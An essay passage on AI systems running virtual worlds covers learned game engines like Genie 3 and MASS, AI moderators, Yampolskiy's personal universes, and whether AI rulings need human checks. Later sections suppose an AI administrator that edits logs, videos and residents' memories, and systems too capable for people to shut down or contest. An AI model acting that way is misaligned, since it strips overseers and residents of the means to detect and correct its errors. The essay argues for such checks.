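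A game master can also treat characters differently because of who they are. The Louvain judge refused to let a female character explore a dungeon alone, on the grounds that this wasn't advisable for a girl, but allowed a male character to do so. Berlaimont and colleagues report this as a flaw. *FAIRGAMER* (2025), a benchmark for such biases, tests whether nationality, class, race and age affect how characters run by language models trade, cooperate and compete. It calls the effect of these biases on fairness in games "under-explored". The benchmark covers characters in the world but not the game master who rules on everyone's actions.

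No published experiment seems to have put several people under one AI game master and compared the rulings each received. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Players could attempt the same actions in their own words while the system logged every ruling, and human game masters who couldn't see the players' names could then decide which rulings were right. The researchers could count the errors in each player's favour and see whether the most persuasive players received more of them.

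## Worlds whose physics is a neural network: Genie 3 and its multiplayer successors

A world model such as Genie 3 produces only pictures, so it doesn't leave text to read afterwards, as a language model running a game does. It also has no written rules, even for gravity, damage or ownership. A player who steps off a ledge falls because the network was trained on recordings in which people who stepped off ledges usually fell.

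### Doom without its code

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, presented GameNGen as the first real-time game engine to run entirely on a neural network. It imitates Doom, the 1993 shooter. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained a software agent to play the original game and recorded its screen and key presses. They then trained a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains, to continue those recordings. Each frame of the imitation takes three steps:

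1. The system collects the last few seconds of frames and the player's key presses.
2. The diffusion model turns noise into a picture that is likely to come next.
3. The picture appears on the screen and joins the stored frames, and the oldest stored frame drops out.

In symbols, with L for the number of stored frames:

next frame ~ p(frame | last L frames, player's action)

*MultiGen* (Po, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on GameNGen, calls this design "frames-as-state" because the recent frames are the only record of the world. If a fireball hits the player and the on-screen health figure drops from 75 to 61, the network has drawn a lower number because lower numbers usually follow such hits, and no code has subtracted 14. Health carries over from one frame to the next mostly because the number stays on the screen. Once a monster behind a closed door no longer appears in any of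 the recent frames, nothing records that it exists.

GameNGen ran at 20 frames a second on one of Google's AI chips. Valevski and colleagues showed ten people short clips of the real game and the imitation side by side and asked which was real. They chose correctly 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the pictures looked right but little evidence about whether the rules held, because the longest clips were about as long as the model's memory, and viewers couldn't see whether a room was still the same after a player left and came back.

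Small errors also build up, since each frame becomes part of the input for the next. To counter this, GameNGen added random noise to the stored frames during training, so that the network learned to continue from imperfect pictures. Po and colleagues adopted the same method. It helps keep the image stable but can't bring back information that has left the window.

### Genie 3 and its minute of memory

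GameNGen produced one game at low resolution. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, produces a new world from a text description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that it runs at 720p and 24 frames a second, and that its worlds "remain largely consistent for several minutes", with visual memory going back as far as one minute. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), the previous version, Genie 2, had a memory of about 10 seconds and didn't run in real time.

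A later talk by Google at the 2026 Game Developers Conference produced a lower figure. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*, relaying a report by Game File, says the worlds lose consistency after about one minute and attributes this to limited memory. TechSpot also reports about a minute, but says the first release of Genie 3 managed only a few seconds. That contradicts DeepMind's announcement, and TechSpot probably confused the first release with an earlier prototype.

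The two figures may partly measure different things. A forest can keep looking like the same forest for several minutes even if the network no longer has the frames that showed a particular tree. For a resident, the shorter figure matters more. If she leaves a lamp on a table, walks around for two minutes and comes back, the frames that showed the lamp are no longer in the one-minute memory, and the network has to draw the table from more recent frames.

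*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced a public web version of Genie 3 in January for adult subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan in the United States. Its worlds last 60 seconds. Users can keep a video of what they did, and others can build on the prompt, but the announcement mentions no way to save the world itself and return to it. By Bartle's definition, which requires a virtual world to go on existing when its players log off, these aren't virtual worlds yet. Google doesn't claim that they are games either. Wccftech reports that Alexandre Moufarek of DeepMind said after a talk that the technology is still far from letting anyone just build a game.

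One feature of Genie 3, which DeepMind calls promptable world events, resembles an administrator's powers. A user can type a sentence to change the world, for example to make it rain or add a new character. The wizards of the old text worlds could do this too, but their commands changed a stored record, while a typed event only changes what the network is likely to draw. If a user typed that a gate was locked, whether it stayed locked when a player pushed it would depend on the network's next few hundred predictions. Rivas and colleagues warn that generated worlds don't always follow the prompt or real-world physics closely. Project Genie launched without promptable world events.

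### Why two players see different worlds

All of this concerns a single player. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list interaction between several independent agents in a shared world as an unsolved research problem, and the frames-as-state design helps explain why.

Suppose two players stand in a room with a chest of gold, and each has her own copy of the network. The first player empties the chest while the second is looking out of the window. The first player's stored frames now show an empty chest, but the second player's last frames of it show a full one. When the second player turns around, her network draws a full chest because that fits everything she has seen, and she takes the gold too. Each screen is consistent with its own past frames, but nothing determines who has the gold, because no record exists outside the two sets of frames.

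Sending the first player's actions to the second player's network wouldn't be enough to keep their worlds the same. Generation starts from random noise, so two copies of the network can fill in an unseen area differently even with the same inputs, and each copy then bases later frames on its own version.

Some researchers generate all the players' views together, like parts of one split-screen picture. Po and colleagues point out that a simple model of this kind has to fix the number of players in training. Computation also grows with each added player. The shared history is still a limited window of pictures, so anything nobody has looked at recently can change.

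MultiGen stores a map of the level, made of points and wall segments, and each player's position and direction outside the images it generates. Every player has her own networks, one to draw her view and one to update her position, but all these networks read from and write to the same store. If one player kills another, the system removes the victim's position from the store, so she disappears from everyone's screen until she re-enters the game.

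Po and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge whether opponents appeared when they should. MultiGen matched the original game on this in 75.4% of frames, compared with 65.3% for a split-screen model. Its recall was 65.1%, so the judge found no opponent in about a third of the frames that should have shown one. In a match, a player could be killed by an opponent who never appeared on her screen. The store holds only walls and players, so small objects and wall patterns may look different the next time someone passes.

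### MASS keeps one state for everyone

Ordinary online games solved the two-chests problem long ago by keeping the authoritative state on one server and having each player's computer draw a view of it. *MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) keeps this arrangement but replaces the server's rules with a neural network. It has two learned parts, a Logic Engine that computes what happens next and a Rendering Engine that draws it.

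A developer first writes a schema, a list of the kinds of thing in the world and the values each may have. This resembles the structured files in *Orchestrated Reality*, except that here no coded rule checks whether a change is allowed. In the largest version of Snake, the game in which a snake grows by eating and dies in collisions, the schema declares 1,024 snakes, 4,096 patches of ground that may hold food, and a clock. Each snake's record holds the cells of its body, its direction and whether it is alive. One step of the game, or tick, then runs as follows:

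1. Every player's computer sends her move to the server.
2. For each record, the system collects the current values, the contents of the nine-by-nine area around it, the owner's move if it has one, and any random input, such as where new food will appear.
3. The Logic Engine predicts the record's next values. A filter limits each field to values that the schema allows, so a snake can head in one of four directions and no others.
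4. The system assembles all the records into the next state, gives it a version number and sends it to everyone.
5. For each player, the Rendering Engine draws the part of that state her camera covers, without using any earlier pictures.

The transition can be written as:

next state = F(current state, all players' moves, random input)

F is a network trained on recorded games. The schema defines what a snake is, but it doesn't include the rules that a snake grows when it eats and dies when it hits another one. The filter therefore guarantees only that the state is well-formed. The state can still be incorrect, for example by listing a snake as "alive" when it has just run into a wall.

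The large version also predicts each record separately. The prediction for one snake uses its neighbours' current positions and intended moves, but not what the network is predicting for them in the same tick. If two snakes reach the same piece of food at once, only training discourages the network from letting both grow. In a world with money or rare items, the same kind of error would duplicate property, and players would soon find and exploit the error.

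### What the Snake results measure

Cai and colleagues compared MASS with several other systems in a smaller two-player Snake arena over 128 ticks. They trained all the systems on the same recorded games. Software then read the positions of snakes and food from the generated pictures and compared them with the original game. "State recovery" in the table is the score for this comparison, from 0 to 1. The event score measures whether changes such as eating and growth appear in the right place at the right time.

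| Measure | MASS | Separate video model for each player | MultiWorld (joint views) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State recovery | 0.764 | 0.128 | 0.067 |
| Views with exactly the right number of objects | 23.4% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| Event score | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.065 |
| Disagreement between the two players' views | 0% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Invalid recovered states | 17.7% | 5.2% | 98.1% |

The separate video models had the problem described in the two-chests example. Where the two players' views overlapped, they did not match on any object that appeared in either view. MASS produced no mismatches, which is nearly guaranteed because it draws both views from one state.

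Two views can agree with each other without matching the actual game. Cai and colleagues also tried a version that shared one state as a grid, without separate records for each snake. Its two views disagreed in only 5.1% of the overlap, but its state recovery was zero. Separate records appear to help because the network doesn't have to work out at every tick which snake is which.

MASS did less well in the other rows of the table. Its event score was hardly better than that of the separate video models, and 17.7% of the states that the software read from its pictures broke the structure of the game, for example because the player's own snake was missing. The separate video models did better on this second measure, although a valid picture can still show the wrong world. The states inside MASS were always well formed, so the errors must have arisen between the state and the picture. One possible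 cause is that the cameras followed the path of the original game, so a snake that had strayed from that path could drop out of view.

Errors build up in the predicted state itself, before anything is drawn. In tests, the state matched the original game in every detail 41.7% of the time after one tick, and never after 32. The snakes' heads were in the right place 99.1% of the time after one tick, 90.2% after 32 and 72.3% after 128. In the version with 1,024 snakes, a vision-language model scored how closely the predicted world matched the original. The average score out of 100 was 91.2 after 100 ticks, 33.8 after 300 and 1.2 after 600, which is half a minute at 20 ticks a second.

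That last figure measures how far the game has diverged from the original, so it doesn't show that the game stopped obeying its rules. If a snake survives a single collision that should have killed it, the rest of the game can follow every rule and still look completely different from the original. Nobody has counted how many individual steps broke a rule. That count would be more useful to a resident, who cares whether her snake should have died and not whether the world resembles one she never saw.

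*MASS* reports running a world with 1,024 simulated players for 10,000 ticks, or a little over eight minutes at 20 ticks a second. Cai and colleagues report no accuracy for this run. In a related test with two to eight snakes, no player input and no new food, the world stayed well formed for 4,096 ticks but began repeating itself after only about 300 different states. The evidence for scale therefore shows only that the system keeps running and that everyone sees the same thing. Snake is also a very simple world, as are the other games they tried, such as Pac-Man and Breakout.

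MASS handles delays the way an ordinary online game does. If updates from the server stop arriving, the player's computer runs the Logic Engine itself, using her own moves and assuming that everyone else does nothing. In tests, her own snake stayed in the right place, but after eight missing ticks her view was only a 43% match for the server's state. When the connection returns, the server's version replaces hers. A resident may therefore have reached food on her screen that was never there in the authoritative state.

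### Counter-Strike without hits, Doom with written damage

Two later systems use explicit state in three-dimensional shooters. *WorldCast* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) imitates Counter-Strike 2. Each player's computer generates her view, and a second network estimates her position from the video and her key presses. Her computer then sends the other players her position and some of the frames it has generated, so that a wall one player has seen looks similar when another arrives.

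WorldCast's approach works much better than generating the players' views together. When all the systems received the players' true positions, WorldCast drew 81.7% of visible players in the right place, compared with 5.6% for Solaris, a joint-generation model that Ye and colleagues had retrained on the same data. Each computer generated more than 16 frames a second with 2 to 16 players.

Ye and colleagues state, however, that no part of WorldCast determines hits, damage or deaths. It also has no central server that holds the authoritative state. Each computer is the authority on its own player, and the others use what it publishes without checking it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty computer therefore changes what everyone else sees. A cheater could exploit this by publishing a false position or claiming to hold a better weapon, whereas in Valve's game he would have to fool a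 server that keeps its own record of where everyone is.

Players' computers can also get positions wrong without any cheating. In one test, the median error in a player's estimated position grew to 2.64 body widths, or about 1.6 metres, within a minute. If someone added a rule for hits that relied on these positions, whether a shot counted would depend on whether the rule used the target's image on the shooter's screen or the position published by the target's computer. The error could put either of them more than a metre from where the target should be.

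*PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to Doom. It stores the game state as a three-dimensional grid of solid and empty space, plus a table of the player, monsters, projectiles and items. One network updates the state and another draws it, and the pictures never influence the state. A monster can therefore come up behind a player who is looking the other way. Many video models can't do this because they tend not to advance events outside the picture. Monsters far from the player stay in the table but stand still until she comes near. The system runs on a laptop at five to seven frames a second.

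Over ten simulated minutes in PlayGen2, between 5.2% and 6.8% of collisions and landings ended with the player more than halfway inside a wall or floor. A coded engine checks every movement against the walls, but PlayGen2 has no such check and relies on the network having learned that walls stop people. Bartle's point about rules in the physics was that a virtual world enforces them by definition, but PlayGen2 enforces its walls only about 94% of the time. A player who keeps jumping at the same spot may eventually get inside the wall, and the administrator would then have to decide whether she is cheating or just using the physics as it is.

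Zhang and colleagues wrote health and death as ordinary rules instead of leaving them to the network. The rules read the state, reduce the player's health and kill the player when it runs out. The researchers present this as a demonstration that developers can add or change a rule without retraining anything.

| System | Game | What the explicit state holds | What updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGen | Doom | Walls; players' positions and directions | A network for each player |
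| MASS | Snake and other simple games | Every object the schema declares | One network for the whole world |
| WorldCast | Counter-Strike 2 | Players' positions, directions and weapons; stored frames | Each player's own computer |
| PlayGen2 | Doom | Solid space; the player, monsters and items | A network, plus written rules for health and death |

### Settling a dispute in a learned world

Suppose a resident complains that her sword disappeared when she turned around. In an ordinary online game, staff can look up the sword in a database, see where it went and put it back.

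In a purely visual world, staff can't look up why something happened. A recording might show a player holding a sword and, ten seconds later, the same player empty-handed, but it wouldn't show the cause. The network drew the hand empty without applying any rule that removed the sword, perhaps because of random noise or because the sword had been off screen for too long.

The operator could type an event that puts a sword in her hand, but this would produce a picture of some sword, which might not look the same or still be there two minutes later. Alternatively, the operator could save the stored frames at regular intervals and restart the world from before the loss. This would work because the frames are the whole state, but it would also undo everything else that had happened since, and the network might lose the sword again at the same moment.

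An explicit state makes the complaint much easier to handle. Staff can compare the versions from before and after the loss, find the field that changed, and correct only that field. They can also tell whether the error is in the state or only in the image. If the state still lists the sword but the screen doesn't show it, the image is wrong and the resident hasn't lost anything. Cai and colleagues use this separation between state and image to trace errors in their own system, and it would be just as useful in an appeal.

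This depends on someone having declared the right fields. None of the four systems is described as having a field for who owns an object. WorldCast comes closest by recording the weapon each player holds, but it accepts whatever the player's own computer reports. If the schema doesn't record property, the network can't protect it and staff can't restore it.

Even with a complete record, nobody can say why the state changed. It may show that a snake was alive in one tick and dead in the next, with another snake's body one cell ahead. A collision is the obvious explanation, but nobody can confirm it from the code, because MASS has no written rule for collisions, only several million parameters trained together.

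An investigator could still run experiments. MASS always chooses the most likely next value and receives its random inputs from outside, so the same state, moves and random inputs should give the same result again on the same software and hardware. Starting from the disputed tick, the investigator could move the other snake one cell away and run the network again. If the first snake now survives, the other snake's position made the difference. By repeating this with many small changes, she could learn fairly well what kills a snake in practice. No one can test a human game master this way, because a person who rules on the same scene twice remembers the first time. But her results would only describe the cases she tried, and a new case could turn out differently.

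She would also need a standard to judge the result against. MASS and PlayGen2 imitate existing games, so researchers can compare each step with the original and count any difference as an error. A world that Genie 3 generates from a sentence has no original. If a resident walks onto a frozen lake and falls through, no document or program establishes whether the ice should have held her, so neither she nor the operator can show whether the ruling was right. At most, she could complain that the ice held someone else, and she would need a record of that.

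Ordinary code should therefore handle anything that residents are likely to fight over, such as death, property and money, by applying written rules to an explicit state, as PlayGen2 does with health. Zhang and colleagues also describe a rapidly growing group of systems in which programs run the whole world and a network only draws it. These systems give up some of the freedom that makes Genie 3 attractive, since a programmer, or an AI system that writes code, has to anticipate what can happen. A mixed design would lose less of that freedom by using the network for details such as how smoke drifts or grass bends, and code for matters such as who owns a sword.

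Written rules don't settle every dispute, because a network still produces what the player sees. If the network fails to draw an opponent standing in front of her, the code can apply the damage rule correctly even though she had no chance to defend herself. To judge her complaint, someone would need the frames from her screen as well as the game state.

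## Proposals for worlds with no human administrator

In all the worlds described so far, a company can change the software or switch it off. Some writers have proposed going further and letting an AI system run an entire world. The most ambitious of these proposals began as an attempt to resolve conflicts between human values.

### A universe for each person

Value alignment means building an AI system that acts on the values of the people it serves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, splits the task into learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will work out how to do the learning and the building, but he thinks combining the values is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

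Voting theory gives one reason for his pessimism. Suppose three people must share a world and disagree about what it should offer:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Peace | Adventure | Solitude |
| Ben | Adventure | Solitude | Peace |
| Cleo | Solitude | Peace | Adventure |

Two of the three prefer peace to adventure, two prefer adventure to solitude, and two prefer solitude to peace. Whichever of these an administrator picks, a majority would prefer another.

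Instead of combining everyone's values, Yampolskiy proposes giving each person their own simulated universe, run by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that keeps adjusting it to their values. The universe can be dangerous or unfair if that is what the person wants. People can visit each other's universes or agree to share one, though a shared universe suits each of them less well, and a "divorce" option lets them separate if sharing goes wrong. Yampolskiy also expects people to be able to undo actions they regret, and argues that if one AI fails, the damage stays inside one universe. That containment depends on the AIs failing independently. If they are copies of one system, the same flaw could affect every universe at once.

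Another superintelligence would serve as the "operating system" of base reality, the physical world that houses the computers, and would divide resources among the universes. Ada, Ben and Cleo would still have some of their conflict, now over computing power. Equal shares might settle it, although a person whose ideal life requires a simulated galaxy would object to getting the same share as one who wants a cottage. Yampolskiy lists this allocation among the proposal's open problems.

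Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are strictly better for everyone except people who want others to be worse off. This seems too strong. A woman may want to live with her brother, who would rather live elsewhere. Her wish isn't malicious, but her universe can offer her only an imitation of him. Yampolskiy thinks residents should probably "forget" that they are in a simulation, to spare them the feeling that nothing outside their own minds is real. She would then take the imitation for her brother, and judging her universe by her satisfaction would mean counting the deception as a success.

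The forgetting also undermines Yampolskiy's ideas for checking whether a universe suits its resident. He suggests that residents could give feedback from inside, watch a recording of themselves from outside, try other universes, or have others review theirs. A resident who doesn't know there is an outside can't ask to go there, so someone else would have to decide when to wake her, and he doesn't say who.

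Each universe is supposed to follow its resident's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. Her complaint about a ruling could therefore also fail because the administrator can reply that a better-informed version of her would approve, and she cannot consult that version to check.

Two philosophers have considered the value of life in such worlds. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would find meaningful once technology had solved their practical problems. He assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and govern it well, so the book starts from good administration. Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, argues that virtual reality is genuine reality and that people can live meaningful lives in it. He compares whoever runs a simulation to a god, with immense power over the world it created and no guarantee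 of being good. If Chalmers is right about the value of virtual lives, an administrator who wrongs a resident does her real harm, even if the world is a game.

### A vote in Minecraft and a bot with the power to ban

Nobody can build a personal universe today because the systems that generate worlds quickly lose track of what is in them. Two smaller experiments put AI agents (language models that take actions on their own) into a shared world and left some of the administration to AI.

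*Project Sid* (2024) placed agents in Minecraft under simple tax laws that they could vote to change. Each tax season, agents received a signal and had 20 seconds to put their taxes into a community chest. Agents commented on the law, and a special agent called the Election Manager turned their feedback into proposed amendments for the vote. The researchers report that agents obeyed the law before it was changed, and that other agents could influence them to change it.

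The Election Manager had more power than its title suggests, because it drafted the amendments and so decided what residents could vote for. If 20 residents complain that a tax is too high and the draft lowers it by a token amount, they can only accept or reject that cut. An audit would need to compare the residents' feedback with the draft to detect this.

*Project Sid* also ran a version with a frozen constitution, in which agents still proposed amendments but none took effect. This was a sensible control, since it helps show whether changing the law, and not just discussing it, affects how much tax agents pay. Bartle's complaint about LambdaMOO's ballots also applies here, because agents ran the elections but people outside the world decided whether the results would have any effect.

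Moltbook went further by giving day-to-day moderation to an AI agent. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. He put his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, in charge of welcoming newcomers, making announcements, deleting spam and shadow-banning abusers, which usually means hiding an account's posts without notifying it. Mint's *What is Moltbook?* quotes him telling NBC News that the bot did all this autonomously: "I have no idea what he's doing." The Week's *Moltbook*, also relying on NBC, reports that Schlicht had largely handed over the running of the site.

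The claim comes from a founder promoting his product, and other claims about Moltbook have proved unreliable. The site advertised 1.5 million agents within three days, but *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz traced them to only about 17,000 human owners. *Moltbook Is a Social Network for AI Bots. Here’s How It Works* (Pillay, 2026) adds that people could post through the site's backend, so an account's name didn't prove that an agent had written the post.

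The evidence about how well the site was policed is better. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. About 10% of the posts carried a spam flag, so something was filtering them, but passwords, other credentials and instructions for attacking computer systems stayed up. The agents hardly policed each other either, as only 1,084 comments received any downvotes. The agents' owners were probably the most exposed because their credentials were on display, although they weren't supposed to be taking part.

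Moltbook controlled its agents mainly through a file of instructions. About every 30 minutes, an agent fetched the file from the site's server and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the file to compare changes in the instructions with changes in the agents' behavior. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, worked immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist. After a redesign of the file in early March, posts per day fell by half.

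Administrators of human residents have no control quite like this, because people's intentions don't come from the server. But limits built into the code also constrain people, and they are attractive to any administrator that can impose them because they work without anyone having to be persuaded.

On March 10, less than six weeks after the launch, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The bot may have handled much of the site's daily moderation by itself, but Moltbook always had a human owner, and Schlicht and his team could still sell it.

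### One system with every task

Even within one company, an administrator's five tasks, from writing rules to running the physics, usually fall to different people and programs, which sometimes disagree or fail to share information. Valve's jurors acquitted players whom its model had flagged. Activision's lawyers went to court without certain evidence, possibly because the company's security team never gave it to them. A system that did everything itself would avoid these problems, but it would also have fewer chances to catch mistakes. If it misreads a rule when judging a case, it will probably misread it the same way when reviewing the ruling.

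An AI administrator could also choose, case by case, between punishing an act and making it impossible. Prevention is plainly better when the act is violent. Mr. Bungle's victims would have preferred a LambdaMOO in which nobody could control another person's character. The choice is harder when the rule itself is flawed.

Suppose an administrator bans gatherings of more than ten residents in the town square. If it punishes offenders, people who think the rule unjust can still gather, others can see what happens to them, and the administrator has to issue a ruling that someone can dispute. If the world's physics instead stops the eleventh person at the edge of the square, there is no protest and no ruling. She may not even learn that a rule exists, because an invisible wall and a software fault feel the same to her. If the administrator also controls chat, it could keep her from finding out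 that anyone else had hit the wall.

An administrator that controls a simulated world's physics also controls the evidence inside it. People who challenge an administrator today rely on records and courts outside its control. Kaushik and Hasan audited Roblox by recording the chat window on their own computers, and the banned Call of Duty player b00lin took his case to a British court. Someone who lives inside a simulation has neither option if her camera, her diary and the courthouse are all objects in the simulated world. Its administrator could edit the log of a disputed event, the video she took of it and the messages in which her friends described it.

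The administrator might also be able to edit a resident's memory. Yampolskiy discusses residents who exist as software, and counts it as an advantage that they are easier to reset to an earlier state of memory. The same reset would erase a resident's memory of anything the administrator had done to her since then. An administrator wouldn't need bad motives to do this. A system that aims to keep a resident content might erase a painful memory to spare her distress, and that memory could be the only remaining evidence that the system had harmed her.

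*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the moral failures of AI systems, includes this kind of control in its definition of domination. One party dominates a person if it has enough power over her information or circumstances that she chooses what it wants her to choose, whatever her own values are. By that definition, an administrator could dominate residents who feel free and say they are happy.

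Losing outside evidence would disable several safeguards together. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether a superintelligence could legitimately hold limited public authority. Rost finds that accountability, the power to shut the system down and the power to contest its decisions are normally separate checks, but that they start to fail together when the system is far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers being able to tell what the system is doing. An administrator that controlled the records could cause the same failure even if it were no smarter than the world's residents.

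### Does a good administrator need a check?

A defender of AI rule can accept all this and reply that a benevolent administrator wouldn't abuse these powers. If it is also more competent than people, letting them overrule it would make things worse. Some arithmetic supports the point about competence.

Suppose an administrator makes 1,000,000 rulings. Residents appeal 80% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. Human reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong rulings that reach them and 2% of the right ones. All these rates are assumed.

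| | Administrator errs once in 1,000 rulings | Administrator errs once in 100,000 rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings before review | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong rulings the reviewers correct | 720 | 7 |
| Right rulings the reviewers spoil | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong rulings after review | 480 | 203 |

Human review roughly halves the weaker administrator's errors but multiplies the better one's by twenty. If an administrator really were as accurate as the better one, that alone would be a reason to leave its rulings in place.

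But residents would have to know which column applied to their world. An administrator that made 1,000 mistakes could report ten, and residents couldn't tell unless someone independent examined a sample of its rulings. The next model update could also change the answer. So the argument can at most support limiting the power to reverse rulings. Outside examination would still be needed, because nothing else could establish that the administrator is that accurate.

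An administrator's benevolence is at least as hard to verify. *Personal Universes* assumes a well-aligned AI that won't tamper with residents to improve its satisfaction scores. That is a fair assumption for an exploratory paper about combining values, but it means the proposal is not evidence that an unchecked administrator would be safe.

### Pettit and the kind master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, objects even to an administrator that is proven to be both kind and competent. In his view, people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not that person ever uses it. He calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him or gives him an unwelcome order, but the slave is still unfree because the master could do either tomorrow and nobody could stop him.

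Such a master can also control the slave without doing anything. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas of liberty to AI, points out that a slave will adjust his behavior to suit the master if he expects trouble otherwise. A resident might likewise avoid criticising an administrator that could delete her home, even if it had never deleted anyone's. The lack of punishments would be partly due to residents' caution.

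Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its actions. Pettit requires that citizens have "equally shared control" over those in power, and Rost doubts that people could exercise it over a system that far outperforms them. He concludes that better institutions alone won't solve this problem and that it needs new theory. Today's classifiers and language models are a much easier case, because people can still read a chat log or watch a match and overrule them.

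Some philosophers reject Pettit's starting point. *Digital Domination* cites Carter as a defender of the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, a resident whom nobody obstructs or is likely to obstruct is about as free as she can be, and worrying about what the administrator could do confuses freedom with security. The two views have different practical implications only if the administrator's goodwill is reliable. When a company can retrain the model or sell the world, a defender of non-interference also has reason to want a check on the administrator, to guard against future interference.

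Human owners already dominate their residents, as VRChat does under its terms, so existing worlds fail Pettit's test too. That doesn't help an AI administrator pass it. Human owners' power is also more limited. A human owner can't watch everyone, needs employees who may refuse or talk to the press, and has an address where a court can send an order. An AI working for that owner would remove the first two limits, but the owner would still be answerable in court. An AI with no owner would remove the third as well.

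An AI might be more impartial than the people it replaces, since it has no friends among the players and doesn't hold grudges. The evidence so far is mixed, since language models running games have favored persuasive players and, in one case, a male character. Even so, a future system could well be fairer than most human game masters, and residents would have good reason to want it as a judge. That would not by itself entitle it to rule them. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who knows better thereby has the right to command. For example, a resident can take her doctor's advice without being obliged to obey the doctor.

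Personal universes seem to remove most of what administrators do now, such as policing theft, cheating and harassment, because each person lives with no other residents. This reasoning assumes that the simulated characters have no experiences of their own. Yampolskiy treats them as mere appearances of people, but if he is wrong, a resident who chooses to play a tyrant has real victims.

Living alone also doesn't reduce the administrator's power over the resident, which is the power that worries Pettit. She would depend on it for everything she sees and everyone she meets. LambdaMOO's residents won binding votes after protesting together. A person alone in her universe would have nobody to sign a petition with, and no neighbor would notice if her administrator began to treat her badly.

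## Does a model give the same ruling twice? Experiments on law and moderation

An AI judge with no friends among the residents can still treat them unequally, because a language model can give two different rulings on the same facts. Suppose one resident gets a week's suspension for a joke, and another makes the same joke without any penalty. The first has a reasonable complaint even if either ruling could be defended by itself. Differences like this can arise in four ways:

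- Between runs, when the operator gives the same model exactly the same text twice and gets two answers.
- Between wordings, when the facts stay the same but the question or the report describes them differently.
- Between models, when the operator retrains or replaces the model and the new one rules differently.
- Between policy texts, when the operator gives the model a longer or shorter statement of the same policy.

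Keeping these apart helps because fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. The best experiments come from law and social media moderation, and none used a game's code of conduct.

### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 hard cases from US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the three judges had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It changed the names, so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case, and left out who had won. The researchers then asked three models which side should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical text.

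The researchers set the temperature to 0. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. The temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. At 0 it should always pick the most likely one, so the same question should get the same answer.

| Model | Questions on which the 20 answers conflicted | Agreement with the real court |
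|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counts as conflicting if even one of the 20 answers differs, so the last row doesn't mean that half of Gemini's rulings were random. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the conflicting questions had nearly unanimous answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who was removed from the bench for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The comparison somewhat overstates the inconsistency of a model that gives the same answer 19 times out of 20.

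A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary. The models sometimes found that it was and sometimes that it wasn't, and each conclusion followed sensibly from the finding behind it. A resident who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

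It is uncertain why this happens at temperature 0, because the companies don't disclose how they run their models. One likely cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Another is that a cloud service may send identical requests to different machines. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after that word can change too.

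All three models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Newer models may do better, since o1, which reasons at length before answering, gave conflicting answers to only 14 of 50 questions even though its temperature was fixed at 1. But *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites growing evidence that larger and more advanced models aren't necessarily more stable than smaller ones.

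Newer evidence also suggests that an operator who tests an AI judge with 20 calls in quick succession can miss inconsistency that appears over several days. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studied how models handle questions that their reference material only partly covers. In its early runs at temperature 0, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

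### When a model leans 70 to 30

Suppose that a model rules against the resident in 70% of runs on a close case, and for her in the other 30%. Two residents with identical cases get different rulings if the first loses and the second wins, or the other way round:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

So the model treats them differently 42% of the time. The operator can reduce this by running each case several times and taking the majority. With five independent runs, the side that wins 70% of single runs wins the vote about 84% of the time, and the chance of unequal treatment falls to about 27%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

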